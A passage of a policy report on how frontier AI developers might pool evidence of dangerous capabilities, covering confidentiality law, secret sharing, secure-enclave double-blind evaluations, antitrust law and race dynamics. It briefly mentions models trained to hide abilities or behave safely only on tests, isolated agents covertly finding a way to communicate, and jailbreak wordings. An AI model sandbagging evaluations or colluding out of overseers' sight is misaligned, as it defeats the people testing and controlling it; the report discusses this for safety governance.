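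INPO's inspections have not prevented every serious lapse. In 2002, INPO reported that weaknesses in safety culture at the Davis-Besse plant had contributed to damage to the reactor vessel's lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

Several conditions that helped INPO are missing in AI. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, so inspectors can apply what they learn at one plant to the next. The NRC can also revoke a plant's licence, whereas American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the threat of tougher regulation helps keep the nuclear industry's self-policing effective. INPO was also better funded. Its 2010 budget of $99 million was about ten times what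 CAISI now gets, and it paid salaries that matched the industry's.

AI developers may also think they have less to lose from one another's failures than the nuclear utilities did. If one company's AI agent causes an incident, a rival could gain its customers, so the rival has less reason to help prevent it. A large enough disaster would probably hurt all the developers, but they might not act on that risk until one happened. From 1975, American nuclear utilities had to help pay for very large accidents at one another's plants, but they didn't create an effective system for policing themselves until after Three Mile Island.

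Insurance also puts less pressure on AI developers. As of late 2025, specialist AI policies covered only small and medium product accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring frontier developers to buy insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could then set safety conditions, and a developer that refused to cooperate would have trouble staying in business.

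Even the nuclear industry is having trouble getting newcomers to join INPO's programmes. Camacho reports that, in April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other companies, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create for small commercial reactors.

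## Can evidence be combined without exposing secrets or hazardous details?

A developer willing to warn its rivals about a danger may still have good reasons to withhold most of what it knows. In the toxin example, the developer's model guided untrained volunteers through a step that earlier models got wrong. A full account of that result could expose trade secrets, the model's weights, hazardous knowledge and the developer's name, and each of these needs a different safeguard.

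The trade secrets include how a developer tests its models and when it plans to launch them. Rivals could profit from knowing either, but the launch date becomes public at launch, and a testing method loses its value as rivals develop their own. Sharing the evidence later, or under a contract that forbids commercial use, may be enough protection.

Model weights need much more protection. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't get the copy back. But testers only need to use the model, so developers can give them access without letting them copy the weights.

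Sharing hazardous knowledge, such as the correct version of the toxin step or a working attack on a power company's network, would be a problem even if every rival kept its promises, because each person who learns it could leak it. Suing the leaker wouldn't undo an attack. The developer therefore has to limit who sees the details and tell everyone else only what they need to check their own models.

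Encryption can't keep the developer's name secret if readers can work it out from the warning. To stay anonymous, the developer has to leave out some details or make them vague, and those details are often what would make the warning useful.

### Legal protection for what developers hand over

American law protects much of what a company gives the government, but the same laws make it harder for officials to warn other companies.

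Anyone, including a competitor, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption (reproduced in a *Statutory Appendix* on the Supreme Court's website) covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would badly hurt its business. Agencies also have special procedures for these records, and the White House science office's rule, in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, applies even to records that only arguably contain exempt material.

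The exemption fits a developer's own test results better than the government's. If CAISI tests a model, the score is CAISI's work, so it is less clear that the government "obtained" it from the developer. A law on cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies might protect such scores. It bars agencies from disclosing the company's confidential information and lets them protect their own findings for up to five years, according to a case summary by Midpage (2013), a legal research service. It isn't clear whether this law covers CAISI's testing agreements.

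The exemption lets an agency refuse a request for the material, while the Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to share it without legal authority. A federal employee who unlawfully reveals a company's trade secrets, or confidential information about its operations, must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The White House order on frontier models lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but requires them to follow existing law, so it probably doesn't authorise anyone to give one company's secrets to another. An official might be allowed to send a general warning that contained no company's information, but the penalties are a strong reason to be cautious. A developer could make this easier if its testing agreement let the tester pass on certain kinds of warning without naming the developer.

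Classification best suits hazardous knowledge, since officials can share classified material only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know. But the engineers who would have to fix the problem may not have clearances. Intelligence agencies often address this by writing a shorter version of a report without the sensitive details. In the toxin example, the classified report could describe the step, and the shorter version could tell developers to retest their models on multi-step laboratory procedures.

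A 2015 law gives companies extra protection when they share information about cyber threats, by limiting their liability and keeping the material from public disclosure. The federal clearinghouse for software flaws depends on these protections, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief from its lawsuit over the testing framework. The protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. The law covers only cyber threats, so it wouldn't help a developer that wanted to share test results about toxins.

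The position in Britain is similar. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The Act exempts information the institute received in confidence, as well as commercially sensitive information unless the public interest favours release. The institute's duty of confidence also limits what it can tell a developer's rivals without that developer's consent. The institute names individual models in many of its posts, so developers have presumably agreed to some disclosure.

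### Why removing the names isn't enough

Suppose an aggregator with five members sends them this anonymous warning: "A model due for release in October scored above 80% on our laboratory test." Only companies A and B plan to release a model in October. Companies B and D both had earlier models that scored in the seventies, while the other three companies' models scored below 50%. Either fact alone leaves two possible companies, but together they point to B.

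At best, each yes-or-no fact about an unnamed company halves the list of companies it could be. Three such facts can therefore be enough to identify one company among five, and two can be enough for a member that can rule itself out. Identifying one company among 5,000 would take about 13.

Averages can also reveal a single company's score. If four members have an average danger score of 30, and the average rises to 40 when a fifth joins, the fifth member's score must be 80 (5 × 40 − 4 × 30).

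Differential privacy is a formal method of hiding individual contributions to an average by adding random noise. It works badly with only five companies, because one company's score can move the average by up to 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With the method's privacy setting at 1, a common choice, the noise needed would have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so a true average of 40 could easily come out as 15 or 65. With 5,000 contributors, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03 points.

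The aggregator could instead wait for similar reports from several members and describe only what the reports have in common. That would hide each company better, but the warning might come too late for the next release.

### Adding up scores without revealing them

Additive secret sharing, a cryptographic method, lets a group calculate a total without any member disclosing its own number. Suppose developers A, B and C score their models' danger on the same test and get 62, 15 and 40. They agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so 1,062 counts as 62.

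1. Each developer splits its score into three numbers. It picks two of them at random between 0 and 999, and chooses the last so that all three add up to its score.
2. It keeps one of the numbers and sends one to each of the other developers.
3. Each developer adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the result.
4. The three announced results add up to the total of the original scores.

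| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 517 | 208 | 337 | 1,062 | 62 |
| B's score | 640 | 91 | 284 | 1,015 | 15 |
| C's score | 455 | 760 | 825 | 2,040 | 40 |
| Announced result | 612 | 59 | 446 | 1,117 | 117 |

The total is 117, so the average is 39. The only number B received from A is 208, and A was equally likely to send that number whatever its score was. B can't learn anything more from the announced results than it could from the total alone.

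But the total can reveal information about individual scores. If B and C compare notes, they can subtract their own scores from it to recover A's (117 − 15 − 40 = 62). Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because they need only the total and the scores they already know. Even without collusion, A can work out that B and C scored 55 between them, so neither can have scored more than that. In a pool of five, four members would have to work together to recover the fifth member's exact score.

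The group could reveal less by calculating only whether the average was above 50. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. But the members would have to limit how many questions they asked, because nine questions, each with a different threshold, would be enough to find the exact total of three scores.

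### Testing a model that the tester can't copy

An outside tester could give every model the same test. But *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that normally either the tester must share its secret questions or the developer must share its secret model weights. A developer that sees the questions might train its model on them, even by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that it could also deliberately train the model to hide its abilities on that test or to behave safely only there.

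Trask and colleagues get around this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. A test works like this:

1. The developer or the tester rents an enclave from a cloud provider.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
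3. If necessary, each side shares a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection and approves the other's code. Either side can black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
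5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it. It then shuts down.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in this way. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers from a reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had seen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither organisation could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes PySyft, the software that managed the tests. Trask and colleagues don't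 report how the model scored.

The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against its users. Google owned the model, provided the cloud service and helped to verify the fingerprint. Some of its code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. A tester that was suspicious of the developer would want to use a different company's cloud, and would probably want to be the one renting the enclave, since whoever rents it can turn it off during a test.

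Enclaves can also help detect when a developer submits one model for testing and releases another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that publishes a signed record linking the test result to a fingerprint of the exact model. If the released model also runs in an enclave, users can check that it is the one that passed. This wouldn't work for a test on a version with its refusals removed, because that version's fingerprint would differ from the public model's.

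### What confidential testing costs

Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of their system with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon enclaves that ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
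| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test that used 10 million tokens would cost $580 instead of $12, and would take one machine about nine weeks instead of 14 hours. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same kind of processor without an enclave, and cost more than that processor mainly because it needed a larger machine. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which contributed to a drop in its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. In a safety test, a compressed model might look less dangerous than the original.

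Newer chips such as the Nvidia H100, which Google used, have enclaves of their own. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, not from the Gemini tests. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system with GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that the overhead can be substantial, particularly for training, because the system has to encrypt data as it moves in and out. A frontier developer could afford a test of a few million tokens under any of these estimates.

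People's time may be harder to find than computing time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined that used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of data in place of real secrets. The trial took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. The computers needed 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing what to run. After the Gemini tests, Trask and colleagues again found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. A pool of five companies would need approval from more lawyers and engineers, though it could reuse an agreement once it had one.

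The Gemini tests also used a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may not give auditors enough information about such a model. Connecting many enclaves could create new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about how a model works.

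### CAISI's work with OpenMined

The US government has started to look into these methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement on 27 March. CAISI and OpenMined plan to use PySyft to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. CAISI wants the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects, such as how much it raises workers' productivity. The announcement gives no timetable and doesn't mention combining evidence from several developers. No results seem to be public yet.

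CAISI could in principle combine the two methods. It could run the same secret questions on five developers' unreleased models, each in its own enclave, and have the enclaves reveal only how many models crossed a danger threshold. Every developer would then learn something about the common risk, and CAISI wouldn't need to know which models had crossed the threshold.

### What the technology can't do

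This would work best for automated tests with clear scores. The toxin test needs volunteers and a laboratory, so its result would have to come from the developer or from someone who observed it.

Secret sharing adds up whatever numbers the developers enter, even if they come from tests too different to average. Nobody can see the individual numbers, so the mismatch would probably go unnoticed. Encryption can't fix this, so the developers would have to agree on a common test first.

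It also can't catch a developer that has a reason to lie. If A entered 2 instead of 62, the average would fall from 39 to 19, and the secrecy would hide the false number. Each developer could lodge a digital fingerprint of its test records beforehand, so that an auditor could later confirm that it hadn't changed them. But the records might still come from a test too weak to find anything.

Hiding the questions also makes problems harder to fix. A developer that gets a bad score without seeing the responses doesn't know what its model did wrong. The tester could show the developer some of the questions its model failed, but would then have to replace them before testing anyone else, or at least before testing that developer again.

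Some evidence can't be reduced to a score. After the Hugging Face attack, other developers needed to know that agents which were supposed to be isolated had found a way to talk to each other, which they could not have learned from an average of risk scores. Someone had to read the agents' messages, work out what had happened and describe it in a way that helped other companies without helping attackers. To share warnings like this, the members of a pool still need someone they all trust to read the raw evidence.

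## Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Even if the pool kept every secret, direct competitors would be talking regularly about their products, and such talks are suspect under antitrust law. Under American law, developers can probably share most evidence about a danger, but agreeing to delay their products because of it could well be illegal. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether developers have only shared evidence or also agreed to delay, since developers that hear the same warning may all delay without any agreement.

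### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and only when there is an agreement. A company that decides on its own to hold back a model hasn't broken section 1, even if its rivals do the same for their own reasons.

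Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court will condemn them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

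Courts give public safety less weight in that analysis than one might expect. A professional society banned its engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could still argue that sharing evidence gives customers a better product, but they can't expect a court to accept that competition between them is too dangerous.

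Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. In another 1978 case, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court observed that even exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive. Courts therefore usually apply the rule of reason, unless the exchange is part of an agreement on prices or output. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a claim that oil companies had shared salary data through a consultant. The court asked how current and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether an exchange could easily do harm in that market.

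Old, averaged results are the legally safest for a pool to exchange, but a developer launching a model next week needs recent results about particular models. The frontier AI market also has few competitors, which makes courts more suspicious of any exchange.

### From sharing a flaw to agreeing on a delay

Safeguard flaws, such as wordings that get past a model's refusals, are probably the least risky thing to share. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that AI companies' exchanges about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences can be similar. Sharing a flaw reveals little about a company's prices or plans, and each company still decides for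 itself how to respond.

The risk rises if companies decide on a response together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as saying that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. One likely worry is that a court could treat an agreement among several developers to cut off the same customers as a boycott.

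Sharing test results on released models also carries fairly little antitrust risk. Rivals can usually buy access to these models and test them anyway, and published comparisons help customers choose. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 exercise. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. If so, antitrust law has already made pooling less useful. But the companies also had commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models private.

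Sharing results and launch dates for unreleased models is much riskier, because rivals can use both to predict what competition they will face. Suppose the developer in the toxin example tells its rivals what it found and that its launch will slip from October to January. A rival that had been hurrying to launch a cheaper model in October can now take longer or charge more, so customers are worse off even though the developers have not agreed to anything.

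The rival needs the toxin result to check its own model but doesn't need the new launch date. An aggregator could keep the dates to itself and use them only to decide how quickly to send a warning. Each company could also limit the warning to its safety staff and whoever approves the release. These precautions help, but the rival could still infer a delay from a serious danger reported two weeks before a launch. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this exchange, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

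Agreeing to delay a release carries the most risk, because a court could see it as limiting output. Felstead finds that the risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause after a failed test, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. If each company instead signed its own contract with a shared auditor that could trigger pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

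Developers would have some arguments for the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its teams. Developers could argue that catastrophic AI risks are just as unusual, especially as most of the potential victims are not their customers. But the Court still struck down the football limits. Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, would help prove that an agreement existed.

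### Could shared evidence be used to prove a pact?

Competitors rarely write down an agreement to limit output, so plaintiffs often have to infer one from how the companies behaved. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs who allege similar behaviour have also needed to allege other facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Private meetings and exchanges of plans can help them do so.

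Successful pooling would produce this kind of pattern. In the five-developer example, when the technology is dangerous, all five hold back their models 17% of the time if each acts alone and 84% of the time if they all follow the majority of the pooled results. An outsider would see five competitors talk in private and then delay their products, even if they had promised one another nothing.

The developers' best defence would be a record of how each made its decision. It could show that the pool reported a danger, that each company then retested its own model, and that nobody discussed what the others would do. It would also help if companies sometimes decided differently, for example because one had a safeguard the others lacked. A message such as "we'll wait if you do" would make the same evidence look much more like part of a pact.

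A lawsuit already shows how plaintiffs can use conversations about safety. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue the slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable.

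*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay about slowing AI development as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the first statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the second as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway.

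This seems a thin basis for proving a pact. Publicly supporting a slower pace isn't the same as promising to delay a particular model, and Amodei's call for a waiver could just as easily show a desire to obey the law. Companies can generally petition the government together without breaking antitrust law, although a judge may admit what they said as evidence of their purpose. But the companies had been holding private talks about safety. If the case reaches the stage where both sides must hand over documents, the plaintiffs would probably ask for records of those talks, and perhaps of the evidence the companies shared.

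According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves to slow AI development for safety, though they don't dispute that it needs to slow. A company that shared evidence through a pool but made its own decisions would have a good answer to that objection.

The case is still at an early stage, with no public sign yet of a ruling on whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

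Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $5 a month during a six-month delay, their losses would total $300 million and the damages $900 million, all of which the plaintiffs could collect from any one defendant. If joining a pool raised a company's chance of losing such a case by five percentage points, joining would add an average of $45 million to its costs, before legal fees.

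### When the government collects the evidence

Developers that send their evidence to a government tester don't exchange anything directly with each other, but plaintiffs could claim that they used the tester as a hub to coordinate. To succeed, plaintiffs would normally have to show an agreement between the companies themselves, as well as each company's dealings with the hub.

Toys "R" Us was the hub in a case from the 1990s. The retailer persuaded toymakers to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs that were undercutting its prices. The toymakers were reluctant unless their competitors did the same, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with one another.

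If CAISI told five developers about a danger and left each to decide what to do, the arrangement would look very different from the retailer's. It would look more similar if an official told each developer that the others would wait as long as it did too. The official might have a much better aim, but each company would still be limiting its output on the understanding that its rivals would do the same.

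Cases about pricing software suggest another risk. Two federal appeals courts recently considered claims that competitors had fixed prices through shared software. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. An aggregator pools such information by definition. It would combine evidence of danger rather than help companies set prices, which should make a large difference. But an aggregator that recommended launch dates would be closer to the pricing software than one that only described the danger.

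Government approval doesn't always protect companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about it and gone along. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court decided that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because they hadn't used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity. The White House's testing process for frontier models is voluntary, so taking part probably wouldn't protect companies that made agreements among themselves.

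Antitrust concerns could get in the way of government testing. Suppose several developers would like to give the government more than 30 days with a new model, but each fears losing customers if it does so alone. Just Security argues that these concerns would probably stop them from agreeing to do it together. A law requiring the longer test would largely remove the problem, because developers would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

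The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection without compulsion. Section 708 allows the president, or an official acting for the president, to invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps with national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The process has several safeguards:

1. The government must find that there is a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
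2. Officials oversee the meetings at which companies develop the agreement and carry it out.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. A company that acts within the agreement then has a defence if someone sues it under antitrust law.

In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. In principle, an agreement for AI could cover pooled test results and even a delay. But the government would have to want one, and no such agreement on AI safety is publicly known. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". His administration therefore seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown, though it might be more willing to sponsor a pool limited to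 evidence of weapons and hacking risks.

### The protection companies have now

The agencies' 2014 statement shows how they might reassure AI developers, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber-threat information, or helping each other deal with the threats, for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act might cover a jailbreak used in hacking, but not the toxin result.

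The 2015 Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent pool. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, and before relying on it, a company would have to check that Congress had renewed it beyond September 2026.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers joint research, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge qualifying research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, which would reduce the $900 million in the earlier example to $300 million if the claim concerned the notified research. But Felstead notes that the law expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. The law also works best for formal projects, and researchers who find an urgent flaw may want to call another company the same day.

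Companies used to have general guidance as well. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and several organisations asked them to address AI safety. They were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has since indicated that it is considering guidance on AI safety. There is no public sign that either agency has issued any.

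Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. These letters became available again in July 2026. A reply can take months, so they suit a standing pool better than an urgent warning. Developers could, however, request a letter before a danger appeared and then use the approved procedure whenever they needed it. A letter would not stop a private lawsuit.

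### The Banks–Schiff bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give AI developers much broader protection. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Nine House members from both parties introduced a bill of the same name that day, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress records. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the proposal mainly as a way to let developers work together against foreign companies that copy their models.

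The text covers much more than copying. It applies to AI that could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, escape human oversight or disrupt critical infrastructure, among other dangers. It would work like this:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about one of these dangers, provided they did so in good faith and exclusively to deal with it. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses.
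- They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval.
- If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had met these conditions.
- The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall.

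The developer in the toxin example could use the first provision to warn its rivals before launch, because the bill covers dangers that appear during development and testing. It might struggle to justify sharing a launch date, since almost everything it did would need to serve the safety purpose. A general finding about sycophancy probably wouldn't qualify.

The bill would leave some legal uncertainty. Plaintiffs could still sue, and a company might have to litigate much of a case before it could prove its defence. The notices to the Justice Department would also stay secret, so customers might not know that a delay resulted from an agreement.

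These measures differ most in whether they cover delays and whether they help against private lawsuits:

| Measure | Sharing evidence | Agreeing to delay | Helps in a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement | Cyber threats | No | Only as persuasive guidance |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Cyber threats | No | Yes, while in force |
| Joint research law | Qualifying research | No | Yes, but doesn't prevent one |
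| Business review letter | Plans the department clears | Only if the department clears it | Only as persuasive guidance |
| Defense Production Act | If the agreement covers it | If the agreement covers it | Yes, as a defence |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Listed dangers | Yes, with prior notice | Yes, as a defence |

None of these would protect a developer from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Mayer Brown reports that European Commission officials, in cases about pricing algorithms, have stressed that they can act against concerted practices or information exchanges without proving a formal agreement. Exchanging launch dates for unreleased models could therefore be risky even if nobody agreed to delay. Companies can defend cooperation that improves products or technology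 if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. That defence suits a shared warning much better than an industry-wide delay. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a pool of companies that sell the same models in Europe and America would need to satisfy both sets of rules.

### Do developers need an exemption?

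Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which could be enough to pool evidence. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that some companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Letting companies warn one another about a danger is much easier to justify than letting them decide together when to sell their products.

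Current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Mondaq quotes Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has said that existing laws apply to dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Woodward, the division's current head, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

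Critics have good reason to fear that incumbents could use safety to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with people recruited to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A pool run by large developers could similarly set a standard that only they could afford to meet. The risk would be smaller if a government tester ran the pool and smaller developers could join, or if the pool reported evidence without setting standards.

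The strongest evidence that antitrust law is holding back cooperation comes from people who want to change the law. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often privately blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration, but its writers helped shape the Banks–Schiff bill, and developers have many other reasons to keep bad news to themselves. The lawyers' caution may still be real, particularly since the *Buist* plaintiffs have treated a request for permission as evidence of guilt. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

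Antitrust experts seem to oppose a formal exemption but see value in guidance from the agencies. Most members of a panel took this view when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked them about cooperation to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one member who thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation but wanted prompt business review letters. Another worried that if agencies let safety benefits justify harm to competition, companies would ask for the same treatment for other social goals.

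Developers could find out how much antitrust law stands in their way by asking the department for a letter on a narrow plan. For example, they could propose to send test results to a government tester, receive only warnings about shared dangers, and make their own release decisions without discussing dates. If the department objected, Congress would have a clearer reason to act. If it approved the plan and the developers still shared nothing, something other than antitrust law was probably stopping them.

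## Could pooled evidence make releases riskier, and what should the pool tell developers?

Even if antitrust officials approved a pool and every member reported honestly, the evidence could lead developers to take more risks. Rivals who see a result like the toxin one learn how advanced the model is as well as how dangerous. Reassuring results can also be wrong, and every member of a pool receives them at once.

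### Warnings that reveal who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
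4. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

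The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for five teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot (μ = 5), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 17% | 39% |
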